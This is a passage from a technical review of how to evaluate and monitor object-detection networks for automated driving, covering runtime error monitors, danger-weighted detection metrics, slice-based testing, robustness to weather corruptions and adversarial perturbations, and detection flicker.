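On the American images, even the best network reached 50% coverage only when the permitted risk was about 29%. On several data sets, one network's risk rose as the monitor became stricter, because the monitor rejected correct pixels before wrong ones. The results are also somewhat optimistic, since Henriksson and colleagues adjusted the range of thresholds to each image, which they say isn't feasible on the road. Differences in labelling and camera position probably account for part of the drop on other data sets.

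### Unfamiliar images and wrong answers

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) explain in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* that a monitor can recognise unfamiliar images perfectly and still miss many errors, because a network can fail on images that closely resemble its training data. They add that the network can also succeed on unfamiliar images.

They illustrate this with a classifier that correctly labeled 93.7% of ordinary small photographs and 80.4% of brightened ones. Suppose a monitor receives 1,000 of each and rejects exactly the brightened images. Its AUROC for detecting unfamiliar images is 1, the maximum. It catches the 196 errors on brightened images but also rejects 804 correct answers, and it accepts all 63 errors on ordinary images. A detector that misses a pedestrian half hidden by a parked car makes the same kind of error as those 63, because the scene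 is not unusual.

Guérin and colleagues compared six monitors in 54 combinations of network and unfamiliar data. They conclude that scoring monitors on how well they detect unfamiliar data can give a false impression of safety and doesn't identify the monitor that best catches errors. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) also judges monitors by whether they reject wrong predictions and accept correct ones, regardless of how familiar the input is.

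The performance of monitors that use a network's internals also depends on how the network was trained. Henriksson found that monitors generally got better at recognizing unfamiliar images as the network's accuracy improved, but quickly got worse once the network began to overfit. In the worst cases, the monitor could no longer separate ordinary test images from random noise. A team should therefore test its monitor again whenever it retrains the network.

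### How well monitors catch detection errors

Research has paid little attention to missed objects. Schotschneider, Pavlitska and Zöllner (2025), in *Runtime Safety Monitoring of Deep Neural Networks for Perception*, list 16 monitors that check a network's inputs, internal activations or outputs. Only one was designed to catch missed objects. Their survey gives no performance figures, but they conclude that no single monitor can cover all the risks.

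*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier et al., 2026) combines three monitors for a detector that finds the runway during landing. The first checks whether the aircraft's position and attitude are within the operational design domain (ODD). The second checks four image properties, such as brightness, for unusual values. The third compares the network's internal values with those from correct detections in training.

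They report each result as a share of all images. The *safety gain* is the share with errors that the monitor rejects, the *residual hazard* is the share with errors that it accepts, and the *availability cost* is the share without errors that it rejects. On 2,212 test images, the three monitors together had a safety gain of 9.7%, a residual hazard of 10.5% and an availability cost of 31.1%. The table converts their results into coverage and risk.

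| Monitor | Coverage | Errors caught | Risk among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0% | 20.2% |
| Position and attitude | 80% | 23% | 19.6% |
| Image properties | 81% | 20% | 19.9% |
| Internal values | 89% | 20% | 18.1% |
| All three | 59% | 48% | 17.7% |

Rejecting 41% of the images at random would catch about 41% of the errors, so catching nearly half of them is only a small improvement. The image-property monitor was hardly better than chance, since it rejected 19% of the images and caught 20% of the errors. It caught every error on images with added noise, but at the mildest noise level it rejected 99.8% of all images, including the 68% that the detector had processed correctly. Dario and colleagues consider this loss of availability too great for safety-critical use.

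Monitors can perform much better if they learn from the detector's mistakes. In *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026) trained a monitor on COCO photographs, including some in which the YOLOv8 detector had found everyone and some in which it had missed someone. The monitor compares the detector's activations with the output of DINO, a large general-purpose image network. Its AUROC for predicting misses was 0.93, compared with 0.53 to 0.54 for three monitors that only measured how unfamiliar an image was. The detector found 64.3% of the people in all images and 84.5% of the people in the images the monitor accepted.

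This comparison favours the new monitor, because the other three had no examples of failures to learn from. Crowded images may also have made its task easier. An image with 20 people is likely to contain at least one miss, so a monitor could score well by rejecting crowded images. Zimmermann and colleagues set the threshold to reject about 5% of the images without misses, but they don't report the total share rejected, so the coverage is unknown.

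The improvement was also much smaller on unfamiliar images. In rain, snow and fog, the share of people found rose from 66.1% to 71.4%. Across six kinds of unfamiliar image, including cartoons and sketches, it rose from 29.1% to 34.2%. The paper's conclusion nevertheless gives 85% for both familiar and new kinds of image, which contradicts its results.

In driving data, errors are harder to predict. *TRIM* (Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati, 2026) trained a monitor to recognise when a lidar detector had missed a road user in a corridor 50 metres long and 11 metres wide ahead of the car. The best version used activations from four successive frames and reached an AUROC of 0.704, compared with 0.686 for a single frame. When set to detect 95% of the frames with a miss, it also raised false alarms on 76% of the frames without one. By these figures, it would accept only about 21% of all frames, and 3.6%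 of those would contain a miss, compared with 15.3% of all frames.

Yatbaz and colleagues took the lidar detector's highest confidence in each frame and treated a low value as a warning that the detector had missed an object. This gave an AUROC of 0.436, which is worse than the 0.5 expected from guessing. They suggest that frames with misses tend to contain more objects, so at least one of them is likely to have a high confidence.

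Rules about how detections should behave over time can catch other failures. In *Taming Silent Failures* (2025), a network failed without warning in 31 of 100 difficult test runs. A monitor that checked the confidence and consistency of the network's detections caught 29 of these failures. In the other two, the network confidently classified a pedestrian as something else, such as a statue, and no rule covered that case. Because the test produced only 31 failures, the monitor's true detection rate could be as low as 81% at 95% confidence, and lower still for failures that its rules don't describe.

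An alarm also has to lead to a safe response. Henriksson and colleagues note that rejecting a prediction doesn't remove the danger and that the car should proceed with caution. If the lidar monitor were set to flag 95% of the frames with a miss, the car would drive cautiously most of the time. Setting it to flag only half of those frames reduces false alarms to 24% of the frames without a miss.

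## Measuring detection errors by the danger they cause

Recall counts every missed pedestrian equally, although a miss directly in front of the car is far more dangerous than one 150 metres away. Suppose a test contains 20 pedestrians near the car and 80 far away. One detector misses five far ones and another misses five near ones, so both have a recall of 95%. If engineers give each near pedestrian a weight of 10 and each far one a weight of 1, the weights add up to 280. The first detector then has a weighted recall of 275/280, or 98%, and the second 230/280, or 82%.

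The weights in this example are invented, and different weights can reverse a ranking. Suppose a third detector finds everyone nearby but misses 30 distant pedestrians. It loses 30 points, while the detector that misses five near pedestrians loses 50. If the weight for near pedestrians is 5 instead of 10, the detector that misses five of them loses only 25 points and ranks higher. Engineers should check whether a ranking holds over a range of plausible weights. They can also derive the weights from accident risk, for example by simulating collisions for each distance band, as Yu and colleagues did.

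### Penalties by type of confusion

The simplest danger-based metric depends only on what the network mistook for what. In *Towards Dependability Metrics for Neural Networks*, Cheng and colleagues suggest these penalties, with more plus signs for more dangerous errors:

| True object | Reported as pedestrian | Reported as vehicle | Reported as background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | correct | ++ | ++++ |
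| Vehicle | + | correct | +++ |
| Background | + | + | correct |

To get a score, engineers replace the plus signs with numbers, multiply each penalty by the number of errors of that type, and add the results. If each plus sign counts as one point, ten missed pedestrians add 40 points, ten pedestrians mistaken for vehicles add 20, and ten false pedestrian detections add 10. A plain error count would be 10 in each case.

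Cheng and colleagues did not test these penalties on a data set or use them to compare detectors, so it is unknown whether they would change how detectors rank. The table also leaves out the traffic situation. Detecting a vehicle that isn't there has the lowest penalty, even though it may cause a rear-end collision if it makes the car brake hard on a motorway. Missing a pedestrian has the highest penalty, however far away the pedestrian is.

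### Weighting by distance and time to collision

Ceccarelli and Montecchi (2022), in *Evaluating Object (mis)Detection from a Safety and Reliability Perspective*, calculate a criticality between 0 and 1 for each object. They assume that the car and the object will keep their present speed and direction. From this they work out three values: the present distance, the closest distance that the two will reach, and the time until then. They convert each value x into a weight, using a limit Z beyond which the weight is zero, and combine the three weights:

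κ(x) = max(0, 1 − x² / Z²)

κ = 1 − (1 − κ<sub>distance</sub>) × (1 − κ<sub>closest</sub>) × (1 − κ<sub>time</sub>)

For example, an oncoming car 50 metres away, approaching at 25 m/s, will pass 3 metres to the side in 2 seconds. With limits of 30 metres for the present distance, 20 metres for the closest distance and 8 seconds for the time until then, its weights are 0, 0.98 and 0.94, so its criticality is almost 1. If a car stays 25 metres ahead, Ceccarelli and Montecchi set the second and third weights to zero. Its criticality is then only 0.31, although it could brake at any moment. They left out acceleration because errors in estimating it would add too much noise.

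The paper uses these criticalities to define a *safety-weighted recall*, which is the total criticality of the detected objects divided by that of all real objects. It also defines a *reliability-weighted precision*, which penalises false alarms more when they appear close to the car or on a collision course, and calculates a *critical average precision* from the two.

Their recall formula can give a perfect score even when the detector misses an object, because the numerator calculates criticality from the positions and speeds that the detector estimated, while the denominator uses the true ones. Suppose that three objects have true criticalities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.3. If the detector misses the third and overestimates the criticality of the other two at 0.65 each, recall is 1.3/1.3, or 1.

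Ceccarelli and Montecchi compared how well nine detectors, two using cameras and seven using lidar, detected cars in nuScenes. They tried 1,500 combinations of the three limits. When a detection had to lie within half a metre of the true position, 567 combinations ranked the detectors differently from average precision. With a tolerance of 4 metres, 1,425 did.

Most of these changes are weak evidence about safety, because the lidar detectors had nearly equal scores to begin with. At a tolerance of half a metre, the leader by average precision scored 0.722 and the runner-up 0.717. In one of the combinations that changed the ranking most, the runner-up moved ahead by 0.7903 to 0.7895. Ceccarelli and Montecchi report no error bars, and differences this small could easily come from the choice of test scenes.

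### Including the severity of a collision

Distance and time show how likely a collision is, but not how badly it would hurt someone. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (Volk, Gamerdinger and colleagues, 2025) also includes severity. They presented the metric at a conference in 2020, before Ceccarelli and Montecchi's model, and posted the preprint online in 2025.

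The score starts as the average of 1 minus the number of misses and false alarms per real object and the mean IoU of the matched boxes, with stricter requirements for boxes close to the car. Volk and colleagues reduce this score if detection takes too long. They then predict where all road users will be over the car's braking time plus 10%. If a missed object comes closer than the safe distance under Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, they multiply the frame's score by a factor for the worst likely collision: 0.9 for almost no effect, 0.75 for minor injuries, 0.5 for serious injuries and 0 for a probable death.

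In one KITTI scene, with speeds increased to create a collision course, a detector found five of nine objects without a false alarm. It scored 0 because it missed a cyclist in the car's path. The score of 0 prevents good detections elsewhere in the frame from hiding a fatal miss. But a detector that misses ten such cyclists would also score 0, so engineers can't use the frame's score to tell which of the two detectors is worse.

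Volk and colleagues compared three detectors on KITTI and in three virtual scenes. Each cell shows mean average precision, then the safety score.

| Scene | YOLOv3 | Faster R-CNN | RRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | 0.51 / 0.48 | 0.64 / 0.46 | 0.69 / 0.69 |
| Motorway | 0.21 / 0.14 | 0.09 / 0.11 | 0.04 / 0.19 |
| Crossing | 0.35 / 0.20 | 0.12 / 0.14 | 0.09 / 0.16 |
| Country road | 0.60 / 0.78 | 0.30 / 0.52 | 0.14 / 0.79 |

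The ranking changed in all four scenarios. On the motorway, RRC moved from last to first, although it detected only 4% of the objects. Volk and colleagues explain that these objects were the most relevant to collisions. The formula may also have raised RRC's score, because the average IoU ignores missed objects. A detector that finds 4 of 100 cars with an average IoU of 0.9 and no false alarms scores (0.04 + 0.9) / 2 = 0.47 before any deductions. The country road contained only two objects, so its ranking is weak evidence.

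### Badly placed boxes and pixels

A detected pedestrian can also be in danger if the box is in the wrong place. *Logically Sound Arguments for the Effectiveness of ML Safety Measures* (Cheng et al.) shows that a higher IoU doesn't always mean a safer box. Suppose a pedestrian's true box is 40 pixels wide and 100 high. A predicted box that covers only the left 24 columns has an IoU of 0.6 and counts as a correct detection at the usual threshold, but 40% of the true box is outside it. A predicted box of 80 × 130 pixels that contains the whole person has an IoU of 0.38 and counts as an error. A car that treats everything outside the predicted box as free space and keeps no extra distance could hit the pedestrian if it used the first box, but not if it used the second.

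They therefore call a detection safe only if the predicted box contains the labelled one. This criterion suits a planner without a safety margin, but a planner with one could accept slightly smaller boxes. The criterion also needs a limit on false alarms or box size, since a box around the entire image would contain every pedestrian.

For networks that label every pixel, the usual IoU already gives more weight to nearby people because they cover more of the image. A pedestrian 10 metres away fills about 25 times as many pixels as one 50 metres away. But this means that mislabelling 4% of the near pedestrian's pixels, perhaps just by blurring the outline, lowers the score as much as missing the distant one completely. Engineers can avoid this by scoring people instead of pixels. For example, they could count a person as missed if the network labels fewer than half of their pixels correctly,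 and weight each miss by distance or time to collision. The threshold of one half is again a judgement, and a team should look separately at errors along the side of the body that faces the car's path.

### Scoring objects and lanes together

The danger of missing an object also depends on how well the vehicle detects its own lane. Missing a car in the next lane may be harmless if the lane detection is correct, but not if the vehicle is about to drift across the line. *EPSM* (Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues, December 2025) evaluates object and lane detection in a single score. Its metric builds on the one by Volk and colleagues, but drops detection time because it correlates strongly with the collision factor.

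For vehicles, they convert the time to collision into a criticality:

C = 1 / (1 + e<sup>3 × (time − 2.5)</sup>)

This gives 0.99 at 1 second, 0.5 at 2.5 seconds and 0.01 at 4 seconds. They calculate similar values for near misses and for vehicles approaching from behind, and use the highest.

A pedestrian has a criticality of 1 when the car is inside a circle around them. The circle's radius in metres is four times the pedestrian's speed in metres per second, or 5 to 6 metres at a normal walking pace. This rule is the weakest part of the metric. A car at 50 km/h reaches a pedestrian 20 metres ahead in 1.4 seconds, but at that distance it is well outside the circle, and the paper gives no value for pedestrians in that case. The circle around someone standing still in the road has a radius of zero.

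Gamerdinger and colleagues multiply the criticality by a severity based on accident statistics. By their formulas, a 40-year-old pedestrian hit by a car at 50 km/h has a 5% probability of dying and an 80% probability of serious injury, which gives a severity of 0.64. For an 80-year-old, the probabilities are 29% and 93%, and the severity is 0.74. The calculation therefore requires each pedestrian's age, which ordinary driving data don't include.

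The object score gives the most dangerous miss a weight of 16, the second most dangerous a weight of 4 and all others a weight of 1. (The paper sorts the objects in increasing order, which would give the least dangerous one the weight of 16, but its explanation makes clear that the most dangerous one should get it.) Suppose that three objects have a criticality of 1 and the detector misses one of them, with a severity of 0.64. If detected objects add no penalty, the object score is 1 − (16 × 0.64) / (16 + 4 + 1) = 0.51. Equal weights would give 0.79.

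The combination with the lane score also emphasises the worse result:

S = 1 − [((1 − S<sub>object</sub>)<sup>5</sup> + (1 − S<sub>lane</sub>)<sup>5</sup>) / 2]<sup>1/5</sup>

An object score of 0.2 and a perfect lane score give 0.30, whereas a simple average would give 0.60. A final step lowers the result if the missed object is in the lane that the system identifies as the car's own, and raises it slightly if a correct lane detection keeps the car away from the object.

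Gamerdinger and colleagues tested the metric on 4,995 frames from 159 accident scenarios in the DeepAccident data set. They used statistical models of sensors instead of real detectors, so they could not test whether the metric changes how detectors rank. Recall averaged 0.95, while the combined score averaged 0.55. In one scenario, the simulated detector missed a car approaching from the left. The object score fell from 0.74 to 0.04 as the car came closer, while the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, stayed between 0.76 and 0.93.

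The example shows that the formula reacts to an approaching danger. But every scenario contained a collision, so the experiment can't show whether low scores are more common before collisions than in safe driving. The verbal ratings are also somewhat arbitrary. A score of 0.55 is "good" on the scale by Volk and colleagues but "bad" on the new scale, although on both it means a low probability of minor injuries.

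### Scoring the effect on the planned path

Planner-based metrics avoid hand-chosen weights by measuring how much a detection error changes the car's plan. Engineers run the planning software twice on the same scene, once with the true objects and once with the detector's output, and compare the two plans. If the detector misses a car parked far behind, the plan stays the same and the error receives no penalty.

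Rønnestad, Ceccarelli and Montecchi (2024), in *Validation of Safety Metrics for Object Detectors in Autonomous Driving*, examine the best-known of these metrics, planning KL-divergence (PKL). It compares the probabilities that the planner assigns to the car's future positions. If P are the probabilities with the true objects and Q those with the detected ones, the divergence is

Σ P × ln(P / Q)

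Suppose only two positions are possible after one second, "braked" and "not braked". With the true objects, the planner assigns them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. With the detector's output, it assigns 0.2 and 0.8. The divergence is 0.8 × ln(4) + 0.2 × ln(0.25) = 0.83. If both runs gave the same probabilities, the divergence would be zero, which is the best value.

Rønnestad and colleagues compared PKL with the criticality model by Ceccarelli and Montecchi, who also co-wrote this study. In one nuScenes scene, the car turns right at an intersection while two vehicles pass in front of it. On the criticality model, a detector called SSN scored better, with a combined score of 0.96 against 0.69 for PointPillars, which had reported two nonexistent cars just in front of the turning car. On PKL, where lower is better, PointPillars scored better, with 0.68 against 3.67. When the researchers added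 one more false car to PointPillars' detections, its PKL rose to 20.74 and SSN scored better on both metrics.

Removing the nearest car from SSN's detections improved its PKL from 3.67 to 3.31, because the new plan happened to be closer to the correct one. Two errors can therefore partly cancel in a planner-based score, even if one is a missed car directly beside the vehicle.

Over 894 scenes with SSN's unaltered detections, the correlation between PKL and the criticality model was only 0.21. It reached 0.58 when the researchers removed detections and kept only scenes with at most four cars. PKL was more sensitive to false alarms, and the criticality model to misses. Rønnestad and colleagues recommend using both, but their experiment didn't measure driving outcomes, so it can't show which metric is right when they disagree.

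A planner-based score also has to be recalculated whenever the planner changes. Suppose one planner slows down for a pedestrian at the kerb and another keeps its speed. If the detector misses the pedestrian, the first planner's output changes and the detector's score drops. The second planner's output stays the same, so the same detector scores higher with the less cautious planner.

### Do danger-based metrics predict collisions better?

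Madala and Avalos Gonzalez (2023), in *Metrics for Machine Learning Models to Facilitate SOTIF Analysis in Autonomous Vehicles*, argue that metrics should focus on whether a wrong output leads to a crash or near crash. Testing this requires a car that drives using each detector's output, at least in simulation.

*On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving* (Schreier, Renz and colleagues, 2023) compared detection metrics with driving outcomes for 16 lidar detectors in the CARLA driving simulator. The detectors came from eight designs, each saved halfway through training and at the end. Each detector was tested on 36 routes of about 1.5 kilometres in dense traffic, with the same tracking and planning software. The table shows how strongly each metric correlated with the number of collisions and with CARLA's driving score, which also includes traffic violations and how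 much of the route the car completed.

| Metric | Correlation with collisions | Correlation with driving score |
|---|---|---|
| Average precision, weighted by inverse distance | 0.955 | below 0.805 |
| nuScenes Detection Score | 0.907 | 0.852 |
| Average precision | 0.903 | 0.805 |
| Average precision, adjusted for direction errors | 0.894 | 0.742 |
| Average deviation of the planned path | 0.770 | 0.784 |
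| Deviation at the end of the planned path | 0.653 | 0.703 |

Weighting objects by inverse distance, so that one 10 metres away counts five times as much as one 50 metres away, best predicted collisions. It predicted the driving score less well than plain average precision did. Schreier and colleagues suggest that it favours cautious cars, which complete less of their routes. The two planner-based metrics predicted both collisions and the driving score less well than average precision did.

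This is some evidence for weighting by distance, but the improvement is small. With 16 detectors, the 95% confidence intervals overlap, at about 0.74 to 0.97 for average precision and 0.87 to 0.99 for the weighted version. The half-trained detectors also made collisions easier to predict, since almost any metric can separate a poor detector from a good one. A carmaker usually has to choose between nearly equal detectors. Schreier and colleagues also calculated the metrics on the scenes each detector encountered on its own drives, while a carmaker would use one fixed set of recordings.

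They used only one planner, and another might have produced a different order. They also measured deviations in metres and did not test PKL itself. As of October 2026, there is no comparable evidence that PKL, the criticality model, the score by Volk and colleagues or EPSM predicts collisions better than average precision.

Collisions are rare even in simulation, which limits what more driving tests can show. *Check Your Blind Spots* (2026) compares several ways of choosing where in the image a detector should look. Five of them had between 2 and 8 collisions each that braking could have prevented, in 465 simulated drives per method. If two methods were equally safe, 10 collisions would be split at least as unevenly as 2 to 8 about 11% of the time by chance. The study therefore also counted how often the car failed to brake when it should have, and found significant differences between methods.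 It describes this as a measure of braking behaviour, not of driving safety.

For networks that drive the car, scores on recorded data are a poorer guide to driving performance. *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (2018) describes two networks with similar average steering errors, one of which crashed in every trial while the other completed most of them. A short, large error in a bend can cause a crash but hardly changes the average. In *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving*, Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar (2025) found an even weaker relationship between offline scores and driving performance than earlier studies had. Their metric, based on uncertainty from lack of knowledge, improved the correlation by over 13%. These results concern driving decisions, so they don't contradict the high correlations for detectors.

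### Evaluating by slice

Engineers can avoid much of the dispute over weights by reporting results for each group of objects separately. *Risk Ranked Recall* (2021) groups objects by collision risk, from imminent to none, and calculates recall for each group. In the example at the start of this section, the first detector finds 100% of the near pedestrians and 94% of the far ones, while the second finds 75% and 100%. Reporting these figures separately requires no weights, but engineers still have to define "near". A natural boundary is the stopping distance, which is about 23 metres for a car that travels at 50 km/h, reacts in half a second and brakes at 6 m/s².

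Other slices come from conditions that experts consider critical. The Lamarr Institute's *An Approach to Granular Testing of Deep Neural Networks* suggests properties that people can understand, such as clothing, skin colour or position, and generates labelled images in CARLA, which records these properties for every pedestrian. In one test, researchers moved a pedestrian around an otherwise unchanged scene and measured the IoU at each position. Performance was better close to the car, as expected, but differed between left and right, so something other than distance also affected it.

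A detector may do poorly on one slice of ordinary recordings, such as pedestrians in dark clothing, because of something else those recordings share, such as being made at night. Suppose that a detector misses 4% of pedestrians by day and 16% at night, whatever they wear. If 80% of the people in dark clothing and 20% of those in light clothing appear at night, the miss rates are 13.6% for dark clothing and 6.4% for light clothing. Dark clothing seems to more than double the miss rate, although it has no effect. Engineers can discover this by comparing dark and light clothing separately for day and night, or by changing only the clothing in a simulator.

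Small slices also produce uncertain results. If the second detector misses 5 of 20 near pedestrians, the 95% confidence interval for its miss rate runs from 9% to 49%. With 500 misses among 2,000 near pedestrians, it would run from 23% to 27%. Danger-weighted averages have the same problem, because a few heavily weighted cases dominate the result. The 100 pedestrians in the example count as only about 38 equally weighted ones (280² / 2,080), by the standard formula that divides the square of the sum of the weights by the sum of their squares.

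To search for weak slices, a team can calculate the miss rate for each condition and each pair of conditions, then rank them by the lower end of the confidence interval. This ranks a slice with 300 misses among 1,000 pedestrians (27% at the lower end) above one with 2 misses among 4 (7%). If the team searches the 1,710 pairs of values from the earlier coverage example with a test that wrongly flags 5% of harmless slices, about 86 pairs will look weak even if the detector performs equally well in all of them. The team should therefore measure the flagged slices again on new images before concluding that they are weak.

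## Measuring robustness to disturbed inputs

A team can also imitate the rain and darkness slices by disturbing images it has already labelled. The disturbed image shows the same pedestrian in the same place, so any lost detection is due to the disturbance. The pedestrian detector can do well on one measure of robustness and badly on others, so engineers need to know three things: how many more people it misses when rain, blur or dirt on the lens spoils the image; how many it misses when an adversary picks the most harmful small change; and whether its boxes stay steady from one video frame to the next.

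### Corruption error

Engineers apply each kind of disturbance, or corruption, at several strengths, usually five. Some corruptions are harder than others for every network, so they divide the network's errors by those of a fixed baseline network on the same images:

corruption error = Σ E<sub>s</sub> / Σ B<sub>s</sub>

Here, E<sub>s</sub> is the network's error rate at severity s, and B<sub>s</sub> is the baseline's. The average over all corruptions is the mean corruption error. A relative version first subtracts each network's error rate on clean images. Suppose that a new detector and an older baseline have these miss rates in artificial rain:

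| Detector | Clean | Severity 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New | 2% | 4% | 6% | 10% | 18% | 32% |
| Baseline | 10% | 12% | 14% | 18% | 24% | 32% |

The corruption error is 70/100 = 0.70, so the new detector misses fewer people in rain. The relative version is (70 − 10) / (100 − 50) = 1.2, because the new detector has lost more of its clean performance. For a safety target, the miss rate matters more than either ratio, because a detector that misses 32% of pedestrians in heavy rain is dangerous even if the baseline is no better.

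This way of scoring became common with ImageNet-C, a set of corrupted web photographs. *DRIVE-C* (2026) argues that such photographs lack the viewpoint and motion of a car's camera, so it applies 12 corruptions at five severities to real driving footage. Its 600 disturbed versions come from only 10 recorded scenarios. *Diffusion-Based Restoration for Multi-Modal 3D Object Detection in Adverse Weather* (2025) uses KITTI-C, which has 27 corruptions that affect the camera, the lidar or both.

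### Detectors in real fog, rain, snow and darkness

*How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (Mahin, Das and colleagues, 2026) tested five detectors, trained only on clear daytime images from BDD100K, on ACDC, which contains real street images taken in bad weather and at night. The table gives miss rates for people for three of the detectors, calculated from their recall.

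| Condition | People in the test images | YOLO11m | Faster R-CNN | DETR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day | 4,242 | 45% | 41% | 45% |
| Fog | 238 | 55% | 47% | 47% |
| Snow | 778 | 53% | 44% | 47% |
| Rain | 1,826 | 58% | 52% | 56% |
| Night | 829 | 64% | 61% | 69% |

Darkness degraded all three detectors more than the other disturbances did. The columns do not allow a fair comparison between detectors, because in clear weather about two in three of the boxes that Faster R-CNN and DETR labelled as people were false alarms, compared with one in four for YOLO11m.

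Mahin and colleagues compare each detector with its own clear-weather performance rather than with a baseline network. They report the percentage by which its mean average precision falls, and count any improvement as zero. For YOLO11m in fog, the drop is 0%, although its average precision for people fell by 10%. Better results for buses and trucks offset that loss, though the fog images contain only 23 buses. A team that cares about pedestrians should therefore calculate the drop for pedestrians alone.

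They also divide a detector's average score over the four bad conditions by its clear-weather score. By this measure, Faster R-CNN is the most robust of the five, with 0.80 against 0.75 for YOLO11m. But YOLO11m scores higher in bad conditions, 0.51 against 0.45, and also in clear weather.

The clear images come from a different data set, so the drops reflect new streets and another camera as well as the weather. Testing on clear images of the ACDC streets would separate the effect of the weather from the rest. Test sets of real bad-weather images also tend to be small. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that Foggy Driving, for example, has 101 images.

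### Do simulated disturbances predict real ones?

If artificial fog affected networks in the same way as real fog, teams could do most of their testing without collecting images in real fog. Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) checked this for networks that label every pixel in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*. They took networks trained on Cityscapes, tested them on Cityscapes images with 15 artificial corruptions and on the real conditions in ACDC, and correlated the scores.

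| Artificial corruption | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 | All conditions in ACDC | 0.759 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

Artificial frost predicted performance in real fog better than artificial fog did. The poor result for night is less surprising because the brightness corruption in this standard set makes images lighter. Each network's worst score across the 15 corruptions predicted its real performance slightly better than its average score did.

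Artificial corruptions are good enough for choosing between candidate networks early on, but a claimed miss rate in fog needs images of real fog. Agnihotri and colleagues go too far when they conclude that nobody needs to photograph bad conditions to test robustness. The correlation between scores in artificial and real conditions shows whether the two tests rank networks similarly, not whether the scores agree. If three networks score 60, 65 and 70 in artificial snow and 30, 32.5 and 35 in real snow, the correlation is 1, yet the artificial test overstates every score by a factor of two. The study also used only the middle severity and no object detectors.

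### The worst small change

Rain doesn't aim at the network's weaknesses, but an attacker can. Cheng and colleagues measure the effect with their adversarial confidence loss. Engineers choose a list of image changes, which may include simple rotations as well as attacks, and a limit on their size. For each test image, they apply every change on the list, record the lowest resulting confidence and subtract it from the original confidence. The metric is the average of these losses. (In the original formula the sign is reversed, so a loss is negative.)

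Cheng and colleagues use the fast gradient sign method as one way to disturb an image. The method uses the network's gradients to find whether lightening or darkening each pixel would hurt the result, then shifts every pixel by the same small amount in the harmful direction. Of three changes tried on an image of a car, this one lowered the confidence most, by 0.22, from 0.91 to 0.69.

The average loss of confidence can mislead if the vehicle uses a confidence threshold. With a threshold of 0.6, the vehicle still detects the car in this image but misses a pedestrian whose confidence falls from 0.65 to 0.55, a drop of only 0.10. The share of pedestrians whose confidence falls below the threshold is therefore more useful. It is also hard to set one size limit for all changes, because a rotation by two degrees and a shift of two brightness steps have no common scale.

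*LipSSD* (Lébé, Prudent and colleagues, 2026) comes from a team that includes engineers from the train maker Alstom and the French railway company SNCF. The team attacked a standard detector, SSD, and two versions designed to react less strongly to small changes. They used driving images from KITTI and simulated runway images from LARD. The table shows mean average precision in percent.

| Images | Detector | No attack | Attack on classes | Attack on box positions | Attack that makes objects vanish |
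|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | SSD | 79.8 | 22.9 | 27.5 | 32.7 |
| KITTI | SLipSSD | 80.0 | 53.8 | 63.8 | 76.3 |
| KITTI | LipSSD | 76.8 | 65.3 | 70.4 | 75.9 |
| LARD | SSD | 95.1 | 2.6 | 1.6 | 16.0 |
| LARD | SLipSSD | 95.4 | 17.2 | 15.4 | 24.4 |
| LARD | LipSSD | 94.8 | 22.4 | 20.3 | 47.7 |

These attacks change the image very little. Lébé and colleagues scale brightness from 0 to 1 and limit the size of the change to 1, where size is the square root of the sum of all squared pixel changes. Their images have 1,024 × 1,024 pixels with three colour values each. A change of size 1, spread evenly, shifts each value by about a seventh of a step on a 0–255 brightness scale. An attacker would need to know the network's weights and have access to the digital image, a much stronger position than that of someone with a printed sticker.

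A score under attack is an upper limit on performance, because a better attack may do more harm. The score also depends on which attacks the developers anticipated. In another comparison, on everyday photographs, Lébé and colleagues trained both SSD and SLipSSD against two kinds of attack. SSD did better on those two, scoring 16.8 to SLipSSD's 13.2 on one of them, but SLipSSD did better on all four attacks that weren't included in the training.

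Making a network more robust to attacks can also worsen its performance on other inputs. On the same photographs without an attack, SSD scored 78.7 and LipSSD 56.6. Abrecht and colleagues warn that training against attacks may also make a network less robust to some natural corruptions. Engineers should therefore repeat the clean and bad-weather tests after every change meant to improve robustness.

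### Flickering detections

Bounding boxes that flicker from frame to frame make object tracking harder, and Abrecht and colleagues count this flicker as a form of brittleness. A simple measure is the flicker rate, which is the number of switches between "detected" and "missed" divided by the number of pairs of successive frames in which the person is visible.

Suppose a pedestrian is visible in 30 frames, which form 29 pairs, and two detectors each miss three frames, a miss rate of 10%. If the first detector misses three frames in a row, it switches twice, for a flicker rate of 2/29, or 0.07. If the second misses three separate frames, it switches six times, for a flicker rate of 6/29, or 0.21.

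Tracking software handles single missing frames better than a long gap, so a higher flicker rate isn't always more dangerous. At 50 km/h and 30 frames per second, a car travels 6.9 metres during a gap of 15 frames. A detector that misses the person in every frame has a flicker rate of zero. Engineers should therefore also report the miss rate and the longest gap.

Boxes can also jitter without disappearing. If a pedestrian's estimated position jumps by 20 centimetres between two frames at 30 frames per second, a speed calculated from those frames alone is wrong by 0.2 × 30 = 6 m/s, and someone waiting at the kerb appears to run into the road. The average change in confidence between frames can give an early warning, because a detection whose confidence swings between 0.9 and 0.65 is close to being lost at a threshold of 0.6.

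To calculate the flicker rate, engineers need video in which the labels follow each person from frame to frame. Without such labels, they can count boxes that vanish for a frame or two and return in nearly the same place, but that count leaves out anyone the detector never found.

### What a certificate guarantees

Tests with corruptions and attacks cover only the changes that someone tried. A robustness certificate is a proof that no change below a certain size, the certified radius, can alter a particular output. Calculating this radius takes the network's weights or many repeated runs, but no labelled examples of each disturbance.

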